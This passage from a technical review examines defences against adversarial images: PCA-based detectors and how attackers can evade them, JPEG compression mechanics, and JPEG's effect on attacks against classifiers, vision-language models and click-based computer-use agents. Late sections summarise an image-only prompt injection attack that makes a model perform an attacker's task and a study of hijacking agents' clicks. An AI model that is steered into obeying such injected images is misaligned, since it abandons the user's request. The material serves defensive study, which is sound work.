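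A classifier based on these minor components separated the two groups with over 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because the minor components contribute almost nothing to the network's prediction. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the differences in those components and still fool the network. Carlini and Wagner exploited the same weakness in the pixel-based detector a year later.

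Li and Li instead apply PCA to the outputs of the convolutional layers, each of which produces a vector of features at every position on a grid. They project these vectors onto the layer's principal components, whiten the coefficients and average their absolute values over the grid, which gives one number per component for each image. They add the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each feature, then train a linear SVM on each layer's statistics to tell clean images from adversarial ones.

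The SVMs form a cascade. Each stage clears the images it classifies as clean with enough confidence and passes the rest to the next, so the detector flags an image only if no stage clears it. If stage i passes on a share tᵢ of the adversarial images that reach it and a share fᵢ of the clean ones, the true and false positive rates of the whole cascade are

T = t₁t₂…tₙ and F = f₁f₂…fₙ

For example, if five stages each forward 97% of adversarial images and 50% of clean ones, together they would catch 86% of attacks and wrongly flag 3% of clean images.

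Li and Li tested the cascade on L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack. It correctly classified 83.4% of images as clean or adversarial for the ImageNet network AlexNet, and 90.7% for VGG. The test set had 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images, so a detector that called everything clean would have scored 71%. In early experiments on VGG, the first layer alone could identify more than 80% of clean images without mistaking any adversarial ones for clean.

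The results were much worse when Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for smaller images and trained and tested it on C&W examples. The first stage caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST at a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 40%. Random guessing would give equal detection and false positive rates, so the first stage was not much better than chance, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

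Carlini and Wagner also report that the full cascade wrongly flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These figures are harder to interpret because the two papers describe the cascade differently. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does, so false alarms accumulate. Under Li and Li's rule, the full cascade cannot flag more clean images than its first stage does at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner also describe the 80% figure as the share of adversarial images detected, whereas in Li and Li's paper it is the share of clean images cleared. The first-stage results are therefore stronger evidence against the method, although they come from smaller images and different networks.

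Li and Li's rule also makes evasion easier in one respect, because an attacker needs only one stage to accept the image. The statistics they use are averages of absolute values, maxima and percentiles, which have gradients at almost every input, contrary to their argument that the lack of a usable gradient would force an attacker to use much slower search methods. Each SVM is also linear, so an attacker could probably optimise one stage's score directly.

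### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Much recent work on PCA and hidden features has a different aim, which is to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. These come from a different source than the training data, as when someone gives a photograph of a room to a classifier trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The basic score is the reconstruction error of the feature vector z from the layer before the output:

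e(x) = ‖(z − μ) − U_K U_Kᵀ(z − μ)‖ = ‖z − μ‖ sin θ

Here μ and U_K come from the features of the training images, and θ is the angle between z − μ and the space spanned by the leading components. Unfamiliar inputs should have larger angles and therefore larger errors. However, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that familiar inputs typically have longer feature vectors, which raises their errors too. A familiar input with length 10 and an angle of 30° has an error of 5, while an unfamiliar one with length 6 and an angle of 45° has an error of 4.2, so the score would wrongly rank the familiar input as more anomalous.

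*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) divides each feature vector by its length before applying PCA. It also uses a nonlinear form of PCA, which can follow curved patterns in the features. *GradPCA* (2025) applies PCA to the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, and scores each input by a cosine, which does not depend on the gradient's length. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the feature vector's length as part of the signal. It measures how much of the vector lies along the leading components, which is usually less for unfamiliar inputs.

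Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use two sets of components, one for the training data and one for a collection of unrelated images. They adjust the network at the same time to separate the features of the two groups. The score is the difference between the two reconstruction errors, so an input is treated as familiar if the training-data components reconstruct it better than the other set does.

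### Accidental novelty and deliberate evasion

In this line of work, out-of-distribution inputs usually come from another dataset, such as a photograph of a room given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Nobody has adjusted the photograph to score as in-distribution. An attacker can adjust an input this way, because these scores are computed from the network's features or gradients and can be added to the attack's loss.

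An adversarial example may even look typical without any such effort. An attack that makes a network classify a cat as a dog may give the cat the hidden features of a typical dog, which the leading components reconstruct well. Carlini and Wagner found something similar with a detector that measures how closely an input's features match those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical than the original images, even though the attack ignored the detector. That detector does not use PCA but relies on the same kind of features.

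In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) compared how well a detector handles accidental novelty and deliberate evasion. Their detector is an autoencoder trained on a single class, such as the digit 8, that treats any image it reconstructs badly as novel. On unaltered MNIST images, its average AUROC was 96.4%. They used PGD, with changes of up to 25/255 per pixel, to make known digits look novel and novel digits look known. The AUROC fell to 5.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the detector rated the known digit as more novel in almost every pair of known and novel digits.

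Their defence applies PCA to the autoencoder's compressed representation, which is a grid of feature vectors. It first replaces each vector with a single number, its coefficient along one learned direction. A second PCA then reduces the resulting grid to eight numbers, from which the network rebuilds the image. Combined with adversarial training, this raised the AUROC under attack to 70.6%, from 35.7% with adversarial training alone.

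Lo and colleagues expected PCA to work better here than in a classifier because a classifier needs enough detail to tell all its classes apart, while a novelty detector has to preserve information about only one class. The detector can discard almost everything else, including much of the perturbation, and it is supposed to reconstruct novel images badly.

They checked this by adding the same PCA step to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Keeping one direction for the feature vectors gave 36.0% accuracy on clean images and 30.6% under PGD, compared with 83.3% and 51.2% for adversarial training without PCA. Keeping 64 directions raised accuracy to 72.7% and 48.3%, still below adversarial training alone. For the MNIST novelty detector, going from one direction to 64 lowered the AUROC under attack from 70.6% to 55.7%.

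The attacks on the novelty detector were white-box and took gradients through the PCA step. Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks with extra loss terms aimed at that step, but these became less effective as those terms were given more weight. A better attack could still succeed. Even against ordinary PGD, the defence worked poorly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the defended detector's AUROC under attack was 24.6%, still worse than guessing, though the undefended detector reached only 55.0% on unaltered images.

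## What JPEG compression does to an image and to a perturbation

JPEG compression discards much of the same fine detail as dropping a photograph's minor components, but it describes every image with a fixed set of patterns, so the defender needs no training data. To use it as a defence, an operator compresses and decompresses each input, then gives the rebuilt image to the classifier.

### The steps of the codec

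The program that compresses an image, called the encoder, starts with colour. It converts each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, into a brightness value Y and two colour values, Cb and Cr. The *JPEG File Interchange Format* specification gives the formulas:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Cb = −0.1687R − 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128

Cr = 0.5R − 0.4187G − 0.0813B + 128

If an attack raises red, green and blue by 1 each, Y rises by 1 and the colour values, Cb and Cr, stay the same. If it raises red and blue by 1 but lowers green by 1, Y falls by only 0.17, while Cb rises by 0.66 and Cr by 0.84.

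The human eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, so most encoders then reduce the resolution of Cb and Cr. By default, the JPEG library libjpeg stores one Cb and one Cr value for every 2 by 2 square of pixels. This largely removes a colour perturbation that alternates between neighbouring pixels, but not one that is the same across the square.

The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, defines the remaining steps in its 1992 JPEG standard. The encoder subtracts 128 from every value, so that the range is centred on zero, and cuts Y, Cb and Cr into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. If s(x, y) is the value in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 7, the transform is

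S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 DCT coefficients S(u, v) is the strength of one wave pattern in the block. The pattern alternates faster from left to right as u increases, and faster from top to bottom as v increases. S(0, 0) is eight times the average value of the block, while S(7, 7) measures a pattern close to a chessboard. The transform itself loses nothing, because the inverse DCT rebuilds the block from its coefficients.

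The main loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step Q(u, v), rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. The decoder multiplies it by the step again:

Ŝ(u, v) = Q(u, v) · round(S(u, v) / Q(u, v))

The standard includes an example table of steps for brightness, based on experiments with human vision:

| v \ u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
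| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

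The quantisation steps are small for low frequencies, at the top left of the table, and several times larger for high frequencies. A second table, for colour, has a step of 99 for most frequencies.

After quantisation, the encoder packs the whole numbers into a compact file without further loss. The decoder unpacks them, multiplies them by the quantisation steps, applies the inverse DCT, adds 128 and clips the results to the range 0 to 255. It then scales the colour values back to full resolution and converts the image to red, green and blue. The packing doesn't change the classifier's input, so a defender could skip it.

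### The quality setting

Users usually choose a quality from 1 to 100 rather than the 64 steps themselves, and the software scales the tables to match. In libjpeg, the scaling percentage is 5,000 divided by the quality for qualities below 50, and 200 minus twice the quality for qualities of 50 or more (Debian's *jcparam.c*). The library rounds each scaled step to a whole number, with a minimum of 1.

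| Quality | Scale | Step for the block average | Step for the highest frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 250% | 40 | 248 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 99 |
| 75 (default) | 50% | 8 | 50 |
| 90 | 20% | 3 | 20 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

According to the ITU standard, when the steps are halved, as they are at quality 75, the rebuilt image is usually almost indistinguishable from the original. Even quality 100 loses some information, because the encoder still rounds every coefficient to a whole number and libjpeg reduces the colour resolution by default.

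### Rounding can erase a perturbation or enlarge it

At quality 50, JPEG divides the highest-frequency coefficient of a brightness block by a step of 99 and rounds the result. A coefficient of 12 becomes 0, and it still becomes 0 if an attacker raises it by 20, to 32. Compression therefore removes both the perturbation and the original value of 12.

Now suppose the same block has an average coefficient S(0, 0) of 160, which is exactly ten steps of 16, and the attacker raises it by 9 to 169. Since 169/16 is about 10.6, it rounds to 11, and the decoder rebuilds the coefficient as 176. Compression has enlarged the perturbation from 9 to 16, so the block is brighter by 2 grey levels (out of 256) instead of 1.1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Feature Distillation* that such enlargement makes JPEG less effective as a defence.

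Whether a small change survives depends on where the original coefficient lies between two rounding boundaries. A rise of 7 from 160 would vanish, because 167 still rounds down to 160. But a rise of 2 from 167 would move the rebuilt value from 160 to 176.

Rounding does not shrink perturbations on average if the original coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries. A change d smaller than the step Q then crosses a boundary with probability d/Q, and when it does, the rebuilt coefficient changes by Q. The average change is therefore (d/Q) · Q = d, the same as the attacker's change. The average squared change is dQ, which is larger than d², so compression makes the perturbation noisier.

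Rounding therefore removes small perturbations reliably only if the original coefficients lie close to multiples of the step. This is true of most high-frequency coefficients in photographs, which are close to zero. It is also true of images already compressed with the same steps and block boundaries, where every coefficient is at or very near a multiple.

### Small and large budgets

The DCT formula also shows how far a given perturbation budget can move a coefficient. If every pixel in a block rises by one grey level, the average coefficient rises by ¼ · ½ · 64 = 8. To move the highest-frequency coefficient as far as possible, the attacker raises pixels where its pattern is positive and lowers them where it is negative. The change is then a quarter of the square of

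|cos(7π/16)| + |cos(21π/16)| + … + |cos(105π/16)| ≈ 5.13

or about 6.6. An attacker with a budget of one grey level can thus move either coefficient by a similar amount, but at quality 50 the step for the highest frequency is six times as large. Starting from zero, the highest-frequency coefficient has to move by 49.5 to survive rounding, which takes a change of about 7.5 grey levels per pixel. The average coefficient, starting from a multiple of 16, needs a change of only about one level. With a change of two levels it moves by a whole step and survives intact from any starting point.

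Liu and colleagues show that if no pixel changes by more than ε grey levels, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε. If a coefficient starts exactly on a multiple of its step, rounding is therefore certain to remove the perturbation when the step is larger than 16ε. At quality 50, 53 of the 64 brightness steps are large enough when ε = 1. None is large enough when ε = 8, a common budget in CIFAR-10 experiments, because the step would have to exceed 128 and the largest is 121.

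These are worst cases, since an attacker cannot push every coefficient to its limit at once. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so if all 64 pixels change by ε, the squared changes to the 64 coefficients add up to 64ε². If that total is spread evenly, each coefficient changes by ε. At quality 75, a change of 1 is less than half of every brightness step. A change of 5 is at least half a step at 14 frequencies, and a change of 10 at 25. All 25 are low or middle frequencies, which carry most of what makes an object recognisable.

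By this arithmetic, compression should reverse many perturbations of one grey level, and fewer as the perturbations get larger. Dziugaite and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested FGSM perturbations of 1, 5 and 10 grey levels at quality 75.

### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why compression helps. In the first, a version of the off-manifold hypothesis, Dziugaite and colleagues treat the set of JPEG images as a flat surface and the perturbation as roughly perpendicular to it.

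The quantisation formula suggests instead that, at a fixed quality, the possible JPEG images form a grid in the space of DCT coefficients, with neighbouring points one step apart along each of the 64 directions. Because the grid extends in all of these directions, no perturbation is perpendicular to it. Compression moves a perturbed image to the nearest grid point, which is the original one only if the perturbation is small enough. The grid also contains far more than natural images, since even pure static can be saved as a JPEG file.

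Dziugaite and colleagues rescaled and cropped each photograph before attacking it. This shifts the block boundaries and changes the coefficients, so their clean images were probably no longer on the grid. Even for the smallest perturbations, compression did not fully restore the network's average confidence in the original label to its level on compressed clean images.

The second explanation is that JPEG removes high frequencies, where adversarial perturbations supposedly lie. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) concluded that this was the main reason accuracy improved. JPEG2000, a later format that uses a different transform and no blocks, also suppresses high frequencies, and it recovered accuracy too. But both formats change many things at once, and the experiment did not remove high and low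 frequencies separately, so it cannot show which part of the compression helped. The paper left tests with different quantisation tables to future work.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) add a third explanation in *SHIELD*, based on human vision. Attackers try to make changes that people cannot see, and JPEG was designed to discard detail that people cannot see, so compression should remove those changes. *SHIELD* also argues that attacks tend to add high-frequency content because attackers do not try to preserve an image's normal mix of frequencies.

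A person can fail to notice a change simply because it is small, and JPEG may still preserve it. Brightening a block by two grey levels, for example, is hard to see but survives compression completely at quality 50. This contradicts the argument from human vision, which depends on JPEG discarding everything invisible.

### The permutation control

Compression might also help simply because it disturbs the image. Perhaps adversarial examples are so fragile that any disturbance of the same size would do. Dziugaite and colleagues tested this by computing the change that JPEG made to each adversarial image,

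Δ = JPEG(x′) − x′

They then shuffled the entries of Δ at random and added the result to x′. Shuffling moves the values to different positions but doesn't change the L2 or L-infinity norm.

The test used FGSM perturbations of one grey level on the ImageNet validation images. OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, correctly classified 23% of the adversarial images with no compression, 48% after JPEG compression, and only 7% with the shuffled changes.

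The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size. JPEG's changes follow the content of the image, whereas shuffling turns them into near-random noise. The paper does not report accuracy on clean images with the same noise, so some of the drop from 23% to 7% may be damage that the noise would do to any image, but that would not explain why real compression raises accuracy.

The control rules out general fragility, but it does not distinguish among the three explanations above, because each depends on the particular changes that JPEG makes. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested looking at the DCT of adversarial images to learn more.

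### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Liu and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations were spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. They concluded that standard JPEG is unlikely to filter them well, because it rounds coarsely only at high frequencies.

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports the opposite, that attackers mainly use high frequencies. It argues that standard networks rely heavily on high-frequency features, which are easier to disturb, while robust networks rely on low-frequency ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that attackers mainly use high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but not on larger photographs.

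They measured how strongly a network's highest score responds to each frequency in a perturbation, using the gradient of the score and its DCT. The response was strongest at high frequencies for a standard CIFAR-10 network under a PGD attack, and at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet. The pattern held for a second convolutional architecture and for L2 attacks. It also held when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, so image size alone does not explain it.

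They also modified PGD to attack one frequency at a time, by zeroing the gradient's other DCT coefficients before each step. On standard CIFAR-10 networks, high-frequency attacks succeeded more often than low-frequency ones. Adversarial training reversed this order on CIFAR-10. On the two larger datasets, it made networks more robust at every frequency but left the overall trend unchanged.

The datasets also differ in how much classifiers depend on low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after randomly deleting 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the 64 frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect on accuracy for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

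The ImageNet findings seem to conflict with the even spread that Liu and colleagues found. The sign function in FGSM probably explains part of the difference. It changes every pixel by the same amount, so where the gradient passes smoothly from positive to negative, the perturbation has a sharp edge, which contains high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that the sign function moves some low-frequency content into higher frequencies in their own L-infinity attacks. The gradient shows where the network is sensitive, but the perturbation also contains frequencies that do little to fool the network.

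Maiya and colleagues argue that the early success of blurring and JPEG misled researchers into thinking that perturbations must be high-frequency. A defender cannot easily run the opposite test of removing low frequencies, because that also removes most of what identifies the object. Maiya and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet pictures could be imperceptible to people, which is further evidence against the explanation based on human vision.

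JPEG compression recovered some accuracy on ImageNet, where networks are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Rounding can explain this even if the attack is not mainly high-frequency. In smooth parts of a photograph, many middle-frequency coefficients are also close to zero, so rounding erases small changes to them.

### How the spectrum follows the model and the attack

The frequency content of a perturbation also depends on the network under attack. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images, one on images that kept only the lowest quarter of their frequencies, and one with adversarial training. They attacked all three using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

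The network trained on low frequencies correctly classified 92.0% of clean images but only 0.05% of attacked images. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 82.0% and 51.7%, respectively. Learning to ignore high frequencies therefore gave the low-frequency network almost no protection. Because the attack follows the network's gradient, the perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies that network had learned to use.

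Huang and colleagues also split perturbations for ordinary networks into low- and high-frequency parts and added each part to clean images. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. When they added artificial noise at one frequency at a time, the Tiny-ImageNet network was much more sensitive to low frequencies, while the CIFAR networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies. They concluded that white-box attacks find the frequencies at which a network is weak.

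Later work broadly agrees, and finds that the network's architecture also matters. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that a standard ImageNet network relies less on high frequencies than one trained on CIFAR-10. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), middle and high frequencies cause the errors in convolutional networks, but low and middle frequencies cause them in transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Maiya and colleagues could not have found this difference, because both of the architectures they tested were convolutional.

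Attackers can also produce perturbations with a different frequency spectrum from that of an ordinary attack. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes PGD attacks on models that process both images and text, with the perturbation restricted to either low or high frequencies. Both versions were highly effective. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) builds perturbations with the decoder of an image-generating model instead of changing pixels directly. It is designed to fool unfamiliar models, but its perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, where JPEG's quantization steps are among the smallest.

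## How well JPEG works when the attacker ignores it

The simplest way to test JPEG compression as a defence is to craft adversarial images against the undefended classifier, then compress them before classification.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 on OverFeat, using FGSM perturbations computed without accounting for the compression. The network classified 58% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

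| Perturbation (grey levels) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

For perturbations of ten grey levels, OverFeat's average confidence in its original label was 4% both with and without compression. Dziugaite and colleagues called JPEG "far from a solution" because even these perturbations were barely visible. Their accuracy figures do not include compressed clean images, but compression lowered the network's average confidence on them.

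### Five transformations compared

Guo and colleagues tested JPEG and four other transformations against FGSM, its iterated form, DeepFool and C&W. They used ImageNet and ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies 76% of clean images correctly. The transformations were:

- Cropping and rescaling, which takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.
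- Bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value to one of 8 levels instead of 256.
- JPEG compression at quality 75.
- Total variation minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and builds a smooth image that roughly matches them.
- Image quilting, which rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, choosing the closest matches from a million patches of clean images.

The size of each perturbation here is its L2 norm divided by the image's L2 norm. If an image's pixels have a root-mean-square value of 130, a ratio of 0.06 means a typical change of about 8 grey levels.

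In the first experiment, the attacker had the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 but did not know about the transformation. Without a defence, FGSM succeeded 80–90% of the time and the other attacks almost always did. Cropping raised accuracy to 40–60%, while total variation minimisation and quilting raised it to 30–40%. Cropping had an advantage because ResNet-50 had been trained with random crops. Quilting lost little accuracy as the perturbations grew, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

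Guo and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images, made for the original network. They call this a black-box test because the attacker has neither the retrained weights nor the transformation. Quilting withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks. The best system combined cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with a different network, and correctly classified 75% of clean images and 70% to 72% of adversarial ones.

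In a third experiment, the attacker had the retrained weights but still did not know about the transformation. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences, while networks with the other three transformations classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly. The paper's main result, that its best defence stops 60% of gray-box and 90% of black-box attacks, therefore does not apply to JPEG. It also does not cover attackers who know about the transformation, and Athalye and colleagues later broke all five transformations.

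The paper also compares its defences with a network trained on adversarial examples made for several models. Under the DeepFool attack, that network classified only 1.8% of images correctly, compared with 51.5% for the combined transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not know that the other system transformed its inputs.

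### JPEG against PCA and other filters

JPEG ranked much higher in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018), which compared it with five other filters. One removed high frequencies directly, two used PCA on a single image, and two used wavelets, which are short wave patterns confined to one part of the picture. The paper tested all six filters on 1,000 images with Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, without retraining it.

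The attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the filters. Against FGSM, iterated FGSM and C&W, JPEG did as well as or better than the other filters in most cases. Two of the other filters did better than JPEG against large FGSM perturbations.

The different ranking is consistent with Guo and colleagues' results, because Shaham and colleagues did not test cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting. They also compressed much harder, at quality 23, where libjpeg's quantisation steps are more than four times as large as at quality 75. They chose this setting, like those of the other filters, to maximise performance in this gray-box test, so an operator who had to choose a setting in advance might do worse.

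JPEG compression at quality 23 lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 88.3%. The better wavelet method lowered it only to 91.1%, but the two PCA methods lowered it to 79.6% and 73.0%. JPEG also gave better protection than PCA in most of these tests.

Shaham and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, using the adversarial images made for Inception-v3 on a newer network, Inception-v4. Perturbations with a ratio below 0.08 reduced its accuracy only modestly, and none of the filters helped against them. JPEG lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.5 percentage points. Compression can therefore lose more accuracy than it recovers when a transferred attack does little harm.

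### Compression strength and JPEG2000

Aydemir and colleagues varied the strength of compression to compare JPEG with JPEG2000. They set it by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely the compressed image matches the image before compression:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change to the pixels, in grey levels. A PSNR of 31 decibels means a typical change of about 7 grey levels, and 23 decibels means about 18. The classifier was Inception-v3, the test set had 1,000 images, and the attacks again ignored compression. The figures below are the percentages of adversarial images classified correctly, with the perturbation size in grey levels listed after each attack's name.

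| Compression | FGSM, 5 | FGSM, 10 | FGSM, 20 | Iterated FGSM, 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.1 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 1.6 |
| JPEG, 31 dB | 36.9 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, 28 dB | 50.2 | 31.9 | 28.3 | 22.9 |
| JPEG, 25 dB | 49.9 | 45.7 | 31.7 | 45.2 |
| JPEG, 23 dB | 37.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 39.3 |
| JPEG, smallest file | 47.5 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 22.9 |
| JPEG2000, smallest file | 63.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 | 51.1 |

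The best of the four fixed PSNR levels for JPEG depended on the size of the perturbation. Against FGSM, it was 28 decibels for perturbations of 5 grey levels, 25 for 10 and 23 for 20. A defender has to choose a setting without knowing how large the perturbation will be, and compressing more than necessary also lowers accuracy.

Iterated FGSM was by far the strongest attack on uncompressed images, leaving only 1.6% correctly classified. JPEG compression at 25 decibels raised accuracy to 45.2%, higher than for FGSM at 20 grey levels. This is probably because iterated FGSM's many small steps fit the perturbation closely to the network's response to exact pixel values, which compression changes. FGSM's single coarse step relies less on exact values, and Kurakin and colleagues had also found its perturbations quite resilient to JPEG. A large recovery in accuracy when the attacker ignores JPEG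 can therefore be due as much to a fragile attack as to a strong defence.

At equal PSNR, neither format was clearly better. JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in nine of the 16 comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie, and several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When Aydemir and colleagues made the files as small as their software allowed, JPEG2000 did better against all four attacks, even though its files were about 5 kilobytes, roughly half the size of the JPEG ones.

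JPEG did not always work best at the smallest file size, so a fairer comparison uses each format's best result against each attack. In that comparison, JPEG2000 leads by 5 to 13 percentage points. Aydemir and colleagues do not report accuracy on compressed clean images, so it is unknown how much compressing this heavily lowers it.

### Vision-language models

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, ran the same kind of test on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. They attacked it using PGD with a budget of 2/255. JPEG raised accuracy under attack from 0.25 to 0.51 on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects, and from 0.45 to 0.68 on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs.

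Accuracy without an attack was about 0.63 on the first set and 0.86 on the second, so JPEG recovered roughly 70% and 55% of the loss, respectively. The 70% recovery is close to what Dziugaite and colleagues found ten years earlier, on a very different model, for perturbations of one grey level.

Xu and colleagues also tested random changes to the image, which did slightly better than JPEG, at 0.55 and 0.70. Their own defence rewords the question several times, splits it into simpler questions and combines the answers. It reached 0.57 and 0.75, and adding JPEG raised these to 0.61 and 0.77. They designed adaptive attacks against the rewording and splitting, but reported none against JPEG.

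JPEG helped less in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tests transferred attacks on eight vision-language models. The reported average success rate fell from 43% to 29% with compression. On OpenFlamingo, an open model, it fell from 99.6% to 74.4%. Two older commercial models were harder to attack even without compression. JPEG reduced the success rate from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 8.8% on Gemini 2.0.

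The reduction was much larger for the attack in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker changes only the image, by about 16 grey levels, to make the model carry out a different task from the one the user asked for. Yang and colleagues made the images using an open model, MiniGPT4-llama2, and tested them on that model and four others. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the five models.

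| Images | Success without a defence | Success after JPEG, quality 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | 90.2% to 100% | 5.9% to 12.8% |
| ImageNet | 69.9% to 100% | 16.5% to 19.4% |
| TextVQA (scenes containing text) | 51.8% to 100% | 6.9% to 24.5% |

With images made using other models, the highest success rate after compression was 36.3%, down from 82.4%.

Yang and colleagues designed the perturbation to survive scaling, rotation, blur, added noise and changes in brightness, but not JPEG. They also penalised high frequencies, partly to make the perturbation less visible. JPEG compression still removed most of the perturbation's effect, so robustness to the other image changes evidently did not carry over. This is also further evidence that JPEG can disrupt more than high-frequency perturbations.

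Most of the attacks in Yang and colleagues' tests were transferred, like those in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, but JPEG stopped far more of the attacks in Yang and colleagues' tests. Whether an attack can fool several models is therefore a poor guide to whether it will survive compression. The models Yang and colleagues tested may also have been unusually alike, since the attack transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different architecture.

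Their success rate counts only cases in which the model did what the attacker wanted. After compression, a model might ignore the attacker's task but still answer the user's question wrongly. Their results for the defences do not include accuracy on the original questions.

### Agents that click and robots that move

Computer-use agents operate software by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct button or field, and a targeted attack succeeds if the click lands on an element the attacker chose. The attacker had the models' weights but did not account for JPEG compression.

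| Model | Processing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG, quality 75 | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| UGround | None | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround | JPEG, quality 75 | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |

The attack success rates count only tasks that the model completed on the unaltered screenshot. Some of the failures that remain under JPEG are probably due to compression rather than the attack. On OS-Atlas, JPEG lowered clean accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so compression alone made the model fail at least 6% of the tasks it had previously completed. This could account for almost a third of the 19.6% attack success rate that remained.

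A slight blur worked about as well as JPEG. It reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks to 20.9% on OS-Atlas and 13.1% on UGround, and that of targeted attacks to about 3% and 2%. The perturbations were fragile in general, so the result is not strong evidence that anything specific to JPEG defeats them. Ran and Zhao warn that the result does not establish robustness against an attacker who takes the processing into account.

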